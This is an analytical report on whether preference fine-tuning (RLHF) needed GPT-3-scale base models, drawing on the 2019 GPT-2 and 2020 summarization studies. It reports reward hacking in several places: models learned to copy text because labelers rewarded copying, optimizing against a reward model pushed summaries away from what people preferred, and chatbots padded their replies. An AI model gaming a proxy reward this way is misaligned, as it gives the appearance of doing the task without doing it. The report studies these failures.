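# Did RLHF need GPT-3-scale models? Base-model capability and the payoff of preference fine-tuning

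## What preference fine-tuning does and how a weak base model could limit it

Preference fine-tuning is further training of a language model on people's judgments of which of its outputs are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2019 OpenAI tried RLHF on its language model GPT-2, with mixed results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that a few thousand human comparisons changed the style of the model's text, but that the summarizers mostly copied sentences. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF on the GPT-3 family. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

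This report uses "capability gate" for the hypothesis that preference fine-tuning yields little until the underlying model passes some level of ability. On this hypothesis, GPT-2 was too weak for the method and GPT-3 was strong enough. But the small model that won in 2022 was less than twice the size of the 2019 GPT-2 model, which had 774 million parameters. OpenAI had also changed the labels, the training recipe and the tasks in the meantime, and any of these could account for the difference in results. Testing the hypothesis requires a clear idea of what preference fine-tuning does to a model.

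### From base model to fine-tuned model

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six per parameter per token, with two for making the prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the largest model had 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.14 × 10^23 operations. "GPT-3 scale" means that size and compute.

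A base model continues text plausibly, so it may follow a question with another question. The usual remedy has three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write example answers, and training raises the probability the model gives to those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

Next comes the reward model, a model that scores how much people would like an output. It typically starts as a copy of the SFT model with the last layer swapped for one that produces a single number, r(x,y), for answer y to prompt x. Labelers compare answers to the same prompt. For each pair, with y_w the answer they preferred and y_l the other, training lowers the loss

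−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The loss is 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 higher than the other, 0.69 when the two tie, and 3.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 lower. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this pairwise loss. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier asked labelers to pick the best of four outputs, and used a generalized form of the pairwise loss. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

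The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot teach a reward model whether the best of several answers is any good.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually one called PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Write ρ for the model at the start of this stage and π for the model in training. The quantity that RL maximizes is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from ρ:

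r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

The average of that logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty also keeps the model close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

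### Training as reweighting

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

To prove this, let π* be the distribution on the right, divided by a constant Z(x) so that its probabilities sum to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* and averaging over answers gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

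Ziegler and colleagues used this formula in 2019 to check how close their training came to the optimum. They found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, which longer training largely closed. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) later based a training method on the formula that needs no separate reward model. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

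Training reweights the answers the model already produces. For any two answers, it multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(reward difference / β). An answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

The formula describes an ideal endpoint, but real training changes shared parameters using a finite number of samples, so what a model learns from one prompt can carry over to another. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that reweighting cannot explain every gain from RL, citing models that learned to combine two skills after practising them only separately. Reweighting is still a good first account of RLHF, and it shows where a weak base model would hurt.

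### A worked example

Suppose that answers to some prompt are either good or bad, and that a good one earns 3β more reward than a bad one. Fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of a good answer by e^3, or about 20. The result depends heavily on how likely a good answer was before fine-tuning. The last column below assumes judges who always prefer a good answer to a bad one and choose at random between two good or two bad answers.

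| Good answers before | Good answers after | Gain (percentage points) | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 50.1% |
| 1% | 17% | 16 | 58% |
| 20% | 83% | 63 | 82% |
| 80% | 99% | 19 | 59% |

A twentyfold improvement has no visible effect when the starting rate is very low, and there is little left to improve when it is high. The gain peaks at a starting rate of about 18%. One mechanism therefore predicts both a threshold and diminishing returns, without any sudden change inside the model. Someone who tested only the first and third rows would conclude that a new ability had appeared.

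The example optimistically assumes a perfect reward and a fixed multiplier. To lift the 0.01% model to 83%, training would have to multiply the odds by about 50,000, which takes a reward gap of almost 11β instead of 3β. Lowering β can achieve this, but the model then drifts much further from the text on which the reward model is reliable. Stiennon and colleagues tested this kind of optimization with an early reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries. Past a point, people liked them less while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the predicted reward was anti-correlated with human preferences.

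The multiplier also depends on luck, since RL can only reinforce answers that turn up in its samples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained several models from Alibaba's Qwen family to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete line. Qwen2-7B's success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, Qwen3-1.7B's from 0.5% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B's from 0.3% to 0.7%. Their odds of success rose by factors of roughly 27,000, 23 and 2, respectively. This is one artificial task with a handful of models, but the multiplier was smallest where the starting rate was lowest, so a weak start limited the gain more sharply than the table shows.

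Two other results from the same experiments suggest that demonstrations or partial credit can overcome this limit. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before or after RL, but supervised training on the line raised its rate to 43%, and RL then raised it to 100%. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%.

Partial credit matters a great deal for RLHF because labelers can rank two answers even when both are bad. Suppose the rewards of a model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Reweighting the answers by exp(r/β), where r is an answer's reward, raises the mean reward by s²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. This gain doesn't depend on the starting model's average quality, so a poor model gains as much as a strong one if the rewards of its answers vary as much.

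There is some evidence that real training behaves like the bell-curve case, where the gain in reward equals s times the square root of twice the KL divergence. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured a roughly linear relation between reward and the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. Whether the reweighting formula implies a gate therefore depends on the task. It implies one for tasks that a model either does or fails to do, but not for tasks where any model's outputs range from worse to better. Writing in a cheerful tone is probably the second kind of task, while writing a summary that has to be both accurate and in the model's own words is closer to the first.

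### Weak judges and unusable products

A weak base model could also make the reward less accurate. All three OpenAI studies built the reward model from a pretrained language model, and a model that understands text poorly will score it poorly. In the worked example, a reward model that captures only a third of the true difference between good and bad answers cuts the multiplier from 20 to 2.7, so the model that starts at 20% reaches 40% instead of 83%.

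A weak model also gives its judges fewer good outputs to learn from. If labelers compare 5,000 sets of four outputs, they see 20,000 outputs. About 4,000 of those will be good if the model succeeds 20% of the time, but only about two will be if it succeeds 0.01% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy at predicting human choices, and doubling the data added about 1.1. At those rates, five doublings of data improve accuracy about as much as three doublings of model size, so a team with a small model could in principle compensate by collecting more comparisons. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, and that larger reward models were more robust when policies were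 optimized against them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that, among reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the smaller models' scores depended more on style than on overall quality.

However, in *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) built judges with as few as 400 million parameters that rivaled models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety preferences, though judging conversation remained difficult. Accuracy on a fixed test may also be a poor guide to how well a judge trains a model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but the direct judges trained better story-writing models in seven of eight matched settings. Larger direct judges continued to improve the results even when they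 were bigger than the 4-billion-parameter model being trained. A learned 32-billion-parameter evaluator, rather than human readers, judged which trained models were better.

That last finding means that, in practice, the reward model and the model it trains need not be the same size. Stiennon and colleagues used the same size for both, while Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for all their models, including the one with 1.3 billion parameters. When a small model does well with a larger reward model, that is evidence about the small model's ability to produce good outputs, but little evidence about whether a reward model of its own size would have sufficed.

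Fine-tuning could also work but leave the model too unreliable to attract users. The model that goes from 1% to 17% good answers still gives bad answers about five times in six. In the worked example, a customer who needs 80% good answers needs a base model that starts at 17% or higher. With a weaker base model, the method would look like a failure if judged by the number of users, even if researchers measured a large improvement.

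### Four measures of payoff

"Did RLHF work?" can therefore mean several things, and the experiments from 2019 onward do not all measure the same one.

Win rate over the base model is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the fine-tuned model's output to the base model's. It counts the effects of everything done after pretraining, including SFT, as effects of RLHF. Win rate over the SFT model measures only what preferences add to demonstrations, so it is the better test of the method. Ouyang and colleagues report that their largest model had a win rate of 85% over plain GPT-3 and 73% over the SFT version.

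The change in benchmark scores shows how fine-tuning affects abilities that the labelers were not directly judging, such as reading comprehension. A fall is called an alignment tax and a rise an alignment bonus. Benchmark scores can fall even as win rates rise. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores drop on several public tests while labelers liked the answers better, and they largely reversed the drops by mixing ordinary pretraining into the RL stage. Bai and colleagues found a tax on their small models and a bonus on their large ones. Finally, absolute usefulness is whether the finished model is good enough for someone to rely on, which a comparison with a weaker model cannot establish.

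Win rates are awkward to compare directly. Going from 50% to 60% and going from 85% to 95% are both ten points, but the second is a much bigger change. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, offers a better scale. It gives each competitor a score and sets the probability that A beats B at

w = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Solving for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(w/(1−w)), the log-odds of the win rate. A win rate of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41, 85% becomes 1.73 and 95% becomes 2.94. The reward model's loss uses the same relation.

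Differences in log-odds add up, so a gain can be split into parts. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, fine-tuned by Ouyang and colleagues, beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time (log-odds of 1.73) and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt containing examples (0.90). The prompt alone therefore accounted for about 0.84, nearly half of the total gain, without any training.

Combining log-odds from separate comparisons gives only approximate predictions. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks. Against the same SFT baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons and the FLAN model won 29.8%, which implies that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. When the two were compared directly, it won 78%. For T0, the prediction was 88% and the result was 79%. Evidently, one score per model doesn't fully capture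 people's preferences, so a difference of a few tenths between log-odds from separate comparisons should not carry much weight.

### What counts as a weak model, and what a gate would look like

The term "stronger base models" conflates parameter count, training compute and capability. Conflating them makes no practical difference in the GPT-3 family, because every size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The 1.3-billion-parameter model therefore had about 130 times fewer parameters than the largest one and used about 130 times less training compute.

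In other models, size and training compute do not go together. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how best to divide compute between parameters and text, estimated by one of its methods that a 175-billion-parameter model should be trained on 4.3 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as GPT-3 was. Developers later trained small models on far more text per parameter than that. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which *UberWeb* (2026) estimates took 3.7 × 10^23 operations. That is more compute than GPT-3's training used, for a model with about a hundredth of the parameters. Good preference fine-tuning results on Qwen3-1.7B would therefore show that RLHF can work without GPT-3's size, but not whether it can work without GPT-3's compute.

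Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to capability. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters beat the previous generation's 3, 7 and 14 billion on more than half of the benchmarks. Fine-tuning depends on a narrower capability, which is how often the starting model produces a good response on the task at hand. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the relevant property coverage, the probability a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses. They prove that coverage determines whether drawing many answers and keeping the best one succeeds, and show that average next-token prediction error can be a misleading guide to it. The film-quotation experiment is a small illustration that size can be misleading too, since Qwen3-8B was the largest model tested and the only one that never produced the line.

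With payoff on one axis and ability on the other, the gate hypothesis has three readings.

On the sharp reading, the log-odds gain is close to zero up to some level of ability and then rises over a narrow range. If reaching that level required a GPT-3-scale model, better labeling could not have made RLHF work in 2019, and small models should gain almost nothing even with modern recipes.

On the smooth reading, the gain from preference fine-tuning grows steadily with the base model's ability, so when RLHF became worthwhile depended on costs and on what users would accept. Qu's scheme for RL on reasoning tasks fits this reading best. It sorts models into regimes by what they can already do, but treats the boundaries as continuous and dependent on the algorithm, the task and the number of samples.

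On the third reading, fine-tuning adds about the same log-odds to any base model, whatever its capability, and the finished model improves with scale only because the base model is better to begin with. GPT-2 would then have been as good as GPT-3 for developing the method, though the results would have been less persuasive.

The 2022 comparison between a small fine-tuned model and a large plain one is not enough to determine which of these possibilities is correct. A win for the small model means that fine-tuning improved it by more than the gap between the two base models, which differ 130-fold in size. That is strong evidence against a threshold at 175 billion parameters, but there could still be one below 1.3 billion. The comparison also does not show whether larger models gained more from fine-tuning. Testing that requires applying the same fine-tuning to models of several sizes and comparing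 each with its own base model.

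## 2019: human feedback applied to GPT-2

Nearly all the human judgments in the 2019 study concern a single size of GPT-2, so the study cannot show whether larger models gain more from preference fine-tuning. But Ziegler and colleagues tried the same method on two very different kinds of task, continuing a story in a given style and summarizing a text. It worked well for style. On the summarization task, labelers liked the model's summaries very much, but the researchers did not. The reason for this disagreement helps separate the limits of the model from the limits of the labels.

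### How the experiment worked

The largest GPT-3 had about 225 times as many parameters as the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. For the style tasks, the researchers first trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a collection of books. They bought human judgments from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and explained each task with short written instructions and 50 to 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. Labelers chose the best of four outputs. The researchers had earlier asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

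The researchers tried to use one network as both the reward model and the policy (the model that RL trains). This failed because they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and two million sampled outputs for the policy, and they could not keep the network good at both tasks without overfitting it to the labels. They therefore trained two separate copies of GPT-2.

In the style tasks, the KL penalty was part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

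The researchers collected labels in two ways. In the offline version, labelers compared only outputs of the untuned model, and the reward model stayed fixed during RL. In the online version, labelers kept judging new outputs as the policy changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Online collection helps keep the reward model's training data similar to the policy's current outputs, but it requires fast labeling. According to OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes.

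### Cheerful and vivid prose

In the style tasks, GPT-2 continued a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens with 24 more, roughly a sentence. Labelers picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After offline training on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Each figure is based on 1,024 excerpts, with three labelers deciding each by majority vote.

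More labels did not help. The models trained on 5,000 comparisons won 48% and 47% of contests against models trained on 20,000. Collecting labels online gave no advantage either.

In log-odds, the gains over the untuned model are 1.99 and 1.82. The largest InstructGPT's gain over plain GPT-3 three years later was 1.73. The tasks differ too much to rank these numbers, but if RLHF needed a GPT-3-scale model, GPT-2's gain should have been near zero, and it was large. People also preferred the sentiment model 77% of the time to a version of GPT-2 trained to score well on a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews, so the human labels evidently carried information that the reviews did not.

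The method also worked on an even smaller model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, when Ziegler and colleagues used the sentiment classifier instead of human labelers to decide the comparisons. With 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons, the model scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

A coding mistake accidentally showed how much feedback could change GPT-2's output. It reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training steered the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping its English natural. The researchers had told labelers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

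These are real gains on a small model, but the task was very narrow. Writing a happy sentence takes no factual knowledge or planning, and any fluent language model does it occasionally. The success of offline training supports this reading, since labelers saw only the untuned model's outputs, and those varied enough to teach the reward model what the labelers wanted.

The KL budget also indicates how much ability the task required of GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues let the descriptive model move 6 nats from its starting point and the sentiment model 10 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence from drawing N samples and keeping the highest-scoring one as ln N − (N−1)/N. By this formula, 6 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 1,100 samples, and 10 nats to picking the best of about 60,000. The actual selection was probably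 milder, because Stiennon and colleagues found that RL moves a model further than best-of-N does for the same reward. Even so, GPT-2 only had to write suitable sentences some of the time before fine-tuning.

### Summaries that copied

The researchers then trained GPT-2 to summarize text from two datasets. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") contains Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, and CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with short highlights. GPT-2 took up to 500 tokens as input and generated up to 75. The main models used 60,000 labels, collected during training, and started from GPT-2 without any training on the human-written summaries.

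For comparison, the researchers built a supervised model by training GPT-2 on the human-written summaries, and a combined model by applying RL to the supervised one. They also included a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text. The table gives the share of 1,024 texts on which a majority of three labelers preferred the summary named first.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
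|---|---|---|
| RL over untuned model | 96% | 91% |
| RL over supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| RL over supervised plus RL | 80% | 74% |
| RL over first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| RL over human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences over human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |

This is one of the largest gains in the RLHF literature when measured by win rate over the base model, at 3.2 in log-odds on TL;DR. Yet labelers slightly preferred the output of a rule that uses no language model.

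Small differences in these results are not very reliable. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of comparisons but lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60%. On news, it beat the 30,000-label model and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to noise from variation between training runs, which were expensive to repeat with human labelers. The same caution applies to online data collection, which beat offline collection about 65% of the time on both datasets (the paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR, but its results table gives 64%).

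The RL model nearly tied with the three-sentence baseline because it had also learned to copy. The next table shows how many sentences each model copied whole from the source, and how many of 30 summaries per dataset made only claims that the source supported. The researchers judged accuracy themselves.

| Summaries | Copied sentences, TL;DR | Copied sentences, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
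|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised plus RL | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RL | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Human-written | 1% | 3% | – | – |

Ziegler and colleagues called their RL models "smart copiers" because the models chose what to copy. On TL;DR, the RL model began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". The untuned model also skipped such openings, so RL may not have taught this skill. The researchers could not establish that their reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copying.

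### What the labelers rewarded

The human-written summaries expose a problem with the labels. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, which should not happen if they were judging how well a summary conveys the text. OpenAI reports that the researchers read the human-written summaries and found them accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The labelers wanted to work fast, and they could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

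The evidence that the 2019 labelers were wrong to favor copied openings is stronger for Reddit posts than for news. Stiennon and colleagues later supervised their labelers much more closely, but those labelers also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human-written highlights. They examined 20 cases where the preference was strong and found it reasonable. Thirteen of the highlights left out a key point and ten contained information missing from the article, probably because news sites write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline. On the Reddit dataset, TL;DR, copied openings did poorly with the better-supervised labelers, so the 2019 labelers' preference for them there still looks like a mistake.

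Ziegler and colleagues also measured agreement on outputs of the untuned model. Two people choosing at random among four summaries would agree 25% of the time. On TL;DR, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% for researcher-labeler agreement, apparently by mistake.) Labelers seem to have agreed with each other more than with the researchers whose standards they were supposed to apply. A shared shortcut would produce this gap, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could be chance.

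On the sentiment task, RLHF worked well even though two labelers agreed just 38% of the time. Random disagreement slows a reward model's learning but tends to cancel out over thousands of labels. When many labelers take the same shortcut, though, their errors all point the same way, and the reward model learns the shortcut as if it were the goal.

Online collection made the shortcut harder to catch. Scale AI checked its labelers by mixing in test questions with known answers, drawn from the untuned model's outputs. As the policy drifted towards copying, its summaries stopped resembling the test questions, so labelers could in principle spot the tests. A poor labeler's choices might also have shaped the reward model before anyone identified the problem.

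### Was the model or the labeling at fault?

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. GPT-2 may have paraphrased so badly that copying was the easiest way to be accurate, and labelers may have rewarded copying because it was quick to check.

Several observations fit the weak-model explanation. The supervised model was trained on human-written summaries, without preference labels, yet only 8 of its 30 TL;DR summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so a labeler who carefully followed the instructions, without taking shortcuts, would choose an accurate copy over a false paraphrase.

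The untuned GPT-2 also copied some sentences, so RL could amplify the behavior. On TL;DR, RL raised the share of copied sentences from about 4% to 71%, which multiplies the odds of copying by about 64. On news, the odds rose by a factor of about 430. This is the reweighting described in the previous section, applied to a behavior that nearly always produced true statements.

But GPT-2's weakness cannot explain why labelers preferred copied openings to human-written summaries, since GPT-2 wrote neither. Only the labeling explanation accounts for that preference. If labelers reward copies, even a much better model that can paraphrase well would learn to copy, because copying would still earn more reward.

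The accuracy check suggests that GPT-2 produced accurate paraphrases often enough for RL to find them with better labels. If 8 in 30 of the supervised model's TL;DR summaries were accurate, and accuracy were independent across samples, 71% of four-way comparisons would include at least one accurate summary. Careful labelers could then have chosen an accurate summary on most posts. In the previous section's worked example, a starting rate of 20 to 30% is close to where preference fine-tuning helps most. This estimate is rough, because with only 30 posts the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, some posts are harder than others, and an accurate summary can still be a poor one.

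RL nevertheless raised the supervised model's accuracy only from 8 to 11 out of 30 on TL;DR and from 19 to 20 out of 30 on news, changes well within chance. Labels that rewarded copying would produce this result, and so would a reward model too weak to detect a swapped name. The second explanation would still be a limit of the pretrained network, but in scoring summaries rather than writing them. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it used the same 774-million-parameter model for both tasks.

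Neither explanation fits the TL;DR results well. Before RL, the supervised model copied 3% of its sentences and the untuned model copied 4%. After RL on labels from the same workforce, the supervised model copied 6% and the untuned model copied 71%. If copying was the safest way to be accurate, or the surest way to please labelers, RL should have made the supervised model copy more than it did. RL learns from a limited number of samples, so the two runs may have reinforced different habits early on by chance.

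Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor and that online collection had made it worse. They planned to collect labels in large batches instead, alternating between labeling and training. Their conclusion is consistent with the labelers' preference for copied openings, which a different model would not have fixed. But the supervised model's errors mean that GPT-2 was also a poor summarizer, so better labels alone might have improved its summaries without making them good. The 2019 study could not weigh the two causes because it neither gave GPT-2 better labels nor gave a stronger model the same ones.

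### Human feedback on smaller models

Other researchers were already training smaller models on human feedback, and some got measurable gains without a large pretrained language model. Each of their systems did a single task it had already learned from examples, so it produced good outputs fairly often before any training on feedback.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used human ratings to adapt a German–English translation model to TED talks. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than GPT-2's, trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs. University students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings, adding 90,000 automatically scored translations to prevent overfitting, and then applied RL. The translation model's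 BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1, but no human judged the final translations.

They also ran the experiment with automatic scores in place of the students' ratings. With a reward model trained on clean scores for the same 800 translations, the translator reached 28.2, barely more than with the human ratings. With unlimited access to the clean score, it reached 32.5. The small network could therefore improve by five points, and it gained only one mostly because so few translations had been rated.

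Unreliable feedback could eliminate even a gain of that size. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to translated product titles. Training directly on the ratings produced no improvement, and randomly shuffled ratings gave the same BLEU score. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their ratings did not correlate with the shoppers'.

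Shoppers' searches and clicks were more useful. The eBay team rewarded translations for containing the words of the search that had led to a click. The resulting model matched search terms more often than one trained on the same logged translations without the reward (68% against 63%), though its BLEU score was almost the same. Most of the BLEU gain over the original translator came from training on translated product titles, regardless of what shoppers thought of them.

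Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019). They used it to train a small system that summarizes an article by selecting sentences from it. Five readers gave the system's summaries an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary. The test covered only 30 articles.

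Their reward model did benefit from pretraining, even though the system it was used to train was small. It encoded text with BERT-Large, a pretrained network from Google that they left unchanged, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings. The same design with encoders built on simple word vectors reached 0.32 and 0.35, and the best version of ROUGE reached 0.29.

Böhm and colleagues also tested a system that rephrased the sentences it selected. Replacing ROUGE with the learned reward raised its ratings from 1.75 to 2.20 on 20 articles, but RL changed only the choice of sentences, not the rephrasing component. Overall ratings were lower than for the copied sentences, and the researchers suspected factual errors. One summary said the boxer Floyd Mayweather had promised to be on time, when the article attributed the promise to his opponent, Manny Pacquiao. GPT-2 made similar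 errors with names. Because human feedback had not changed the rephrasing component here, the error supports the view that accurate paraphrase was hard for language models of the time.

Small models did less well at conversation. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent chatbots on about 14,000 exchanges with people, rewarding signs of enjoyment such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer conversations. They used a KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues later adopted. Chatbots trained without the penalty asked a question every turn and padded their replies with nonsense. Adding it made them polite and cheerful, and people reacted more warmly to them than to the untuned model but did not rate the quality of their conversation any higher. The researchers attributed this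 to their rewards, which captured only part of what makes a conversation good.

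## 2020: summarization with larger models and better labels

In September 2020, several researchers from the 2019 study published a second attempt at summarizing Reddit posts. This time labelers preferred the model's summaries to the posters' own, and their choices largely matched the researchers'. The models were larger than GPT-2, but the researchers had also changed almost every other part of the experiment, so we can't tell from this result alone what had been missing in 2019.

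### The second attempt

Stiennon and colleagues used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens. Pretraining the larger model took at most 1.2 × 10^22 operations, counting six per parameter per token. That is about 4% of GPT-3's training compute, and the smaller model took less than 1%.

The researchers first fine-tuned these models to imitate the posters' summaries in TL;DR, the Reddit dataset from 2019. Labelers then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained reward models on their choices. Finally, they ran RL with a KL penalty for a million sampled summaries. This stage took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7B model.

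Stiennon and colleagues also gave PPO's value function its own network. The value function estimates how much reward a half-written summary will eventually earn, and PPO uses these estimates to work out which tokens helped. In 2019 the value function and the policy shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because early updates to the value function could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. In a direct test, the separate networks earned clearly more reward.

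To measure quality, labelers compared each model's summary with the poster's own, called the reference summary. The first two results below come from the paper, and the other two come from OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

| Model | Preferred to the reference summary | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, supervised only | 43% | −0.28 |
| 1.3B, human feedback | 61% | 0.45 |
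| 6.7B, human feedback | 70% | 0.85 |
| 6.7B, human feedback, adjusted for length | 65% | 0.62 |

The 1.3B feedback model is 0.73 ahead of a supervised model ten times its size, which implies that it would win about 67% of direct comparisons. The 6.7B feedback model should beat the 1.3B feedback model about 60% of the time. These predictions, like those for the InstructGPT comparisons, can be off by several percentage points.

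Length accounts for part of the gain. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the 48-token limit. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the preferred summary from the two models' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to compare the models at equal length. At 6.7B parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised one.

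Labelers also rated summaries on a seven-point scale. They gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the 6.7B feedback model's summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the reference summaries. Compared with the supervised model, feedback multiplied the odds of a perfect score by about 3.3. The supervised model's 20% is close to the starting rate that showed the largest gain in the first section's worked example.

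The comparison with the 13B model is less impressive than it looks. A supervised model learns to imitate the posters, and a perfect imitator would win only about half of its comparisons against them. Careful sampling can raise that somewhat, but extra parameters have little room to help. Training on feedback isn't limited in this way. The result therefore shows that imitating mediocre summaries makes poor use of a large model, which is a weaker claim than saying that feedback is worth a tenfold increase in size. A fairer comparison would have used a model trained on good summaries written by the same labelers, at the same cost, but Stiennon and colleagues did not build one because of the expense.

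### Everything else that changed

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Pretraining text | WebText, a collection of web pages | Common Crawl, WebText, books and Wikipedia |
| Starting point for RL | GPT-2 with no training on summaries, in the main runs | A model fine-tuned on the posters' summaries |
| Reddit posts | TL;DR posts, cut to 500 tokens | 123,169 posts left after filtering out duplicates, some topics and forums, and summaries outside 24 to 48 tokens |
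| Length of the model's summaries | Up to 75 tokens | Under 48 tokens |
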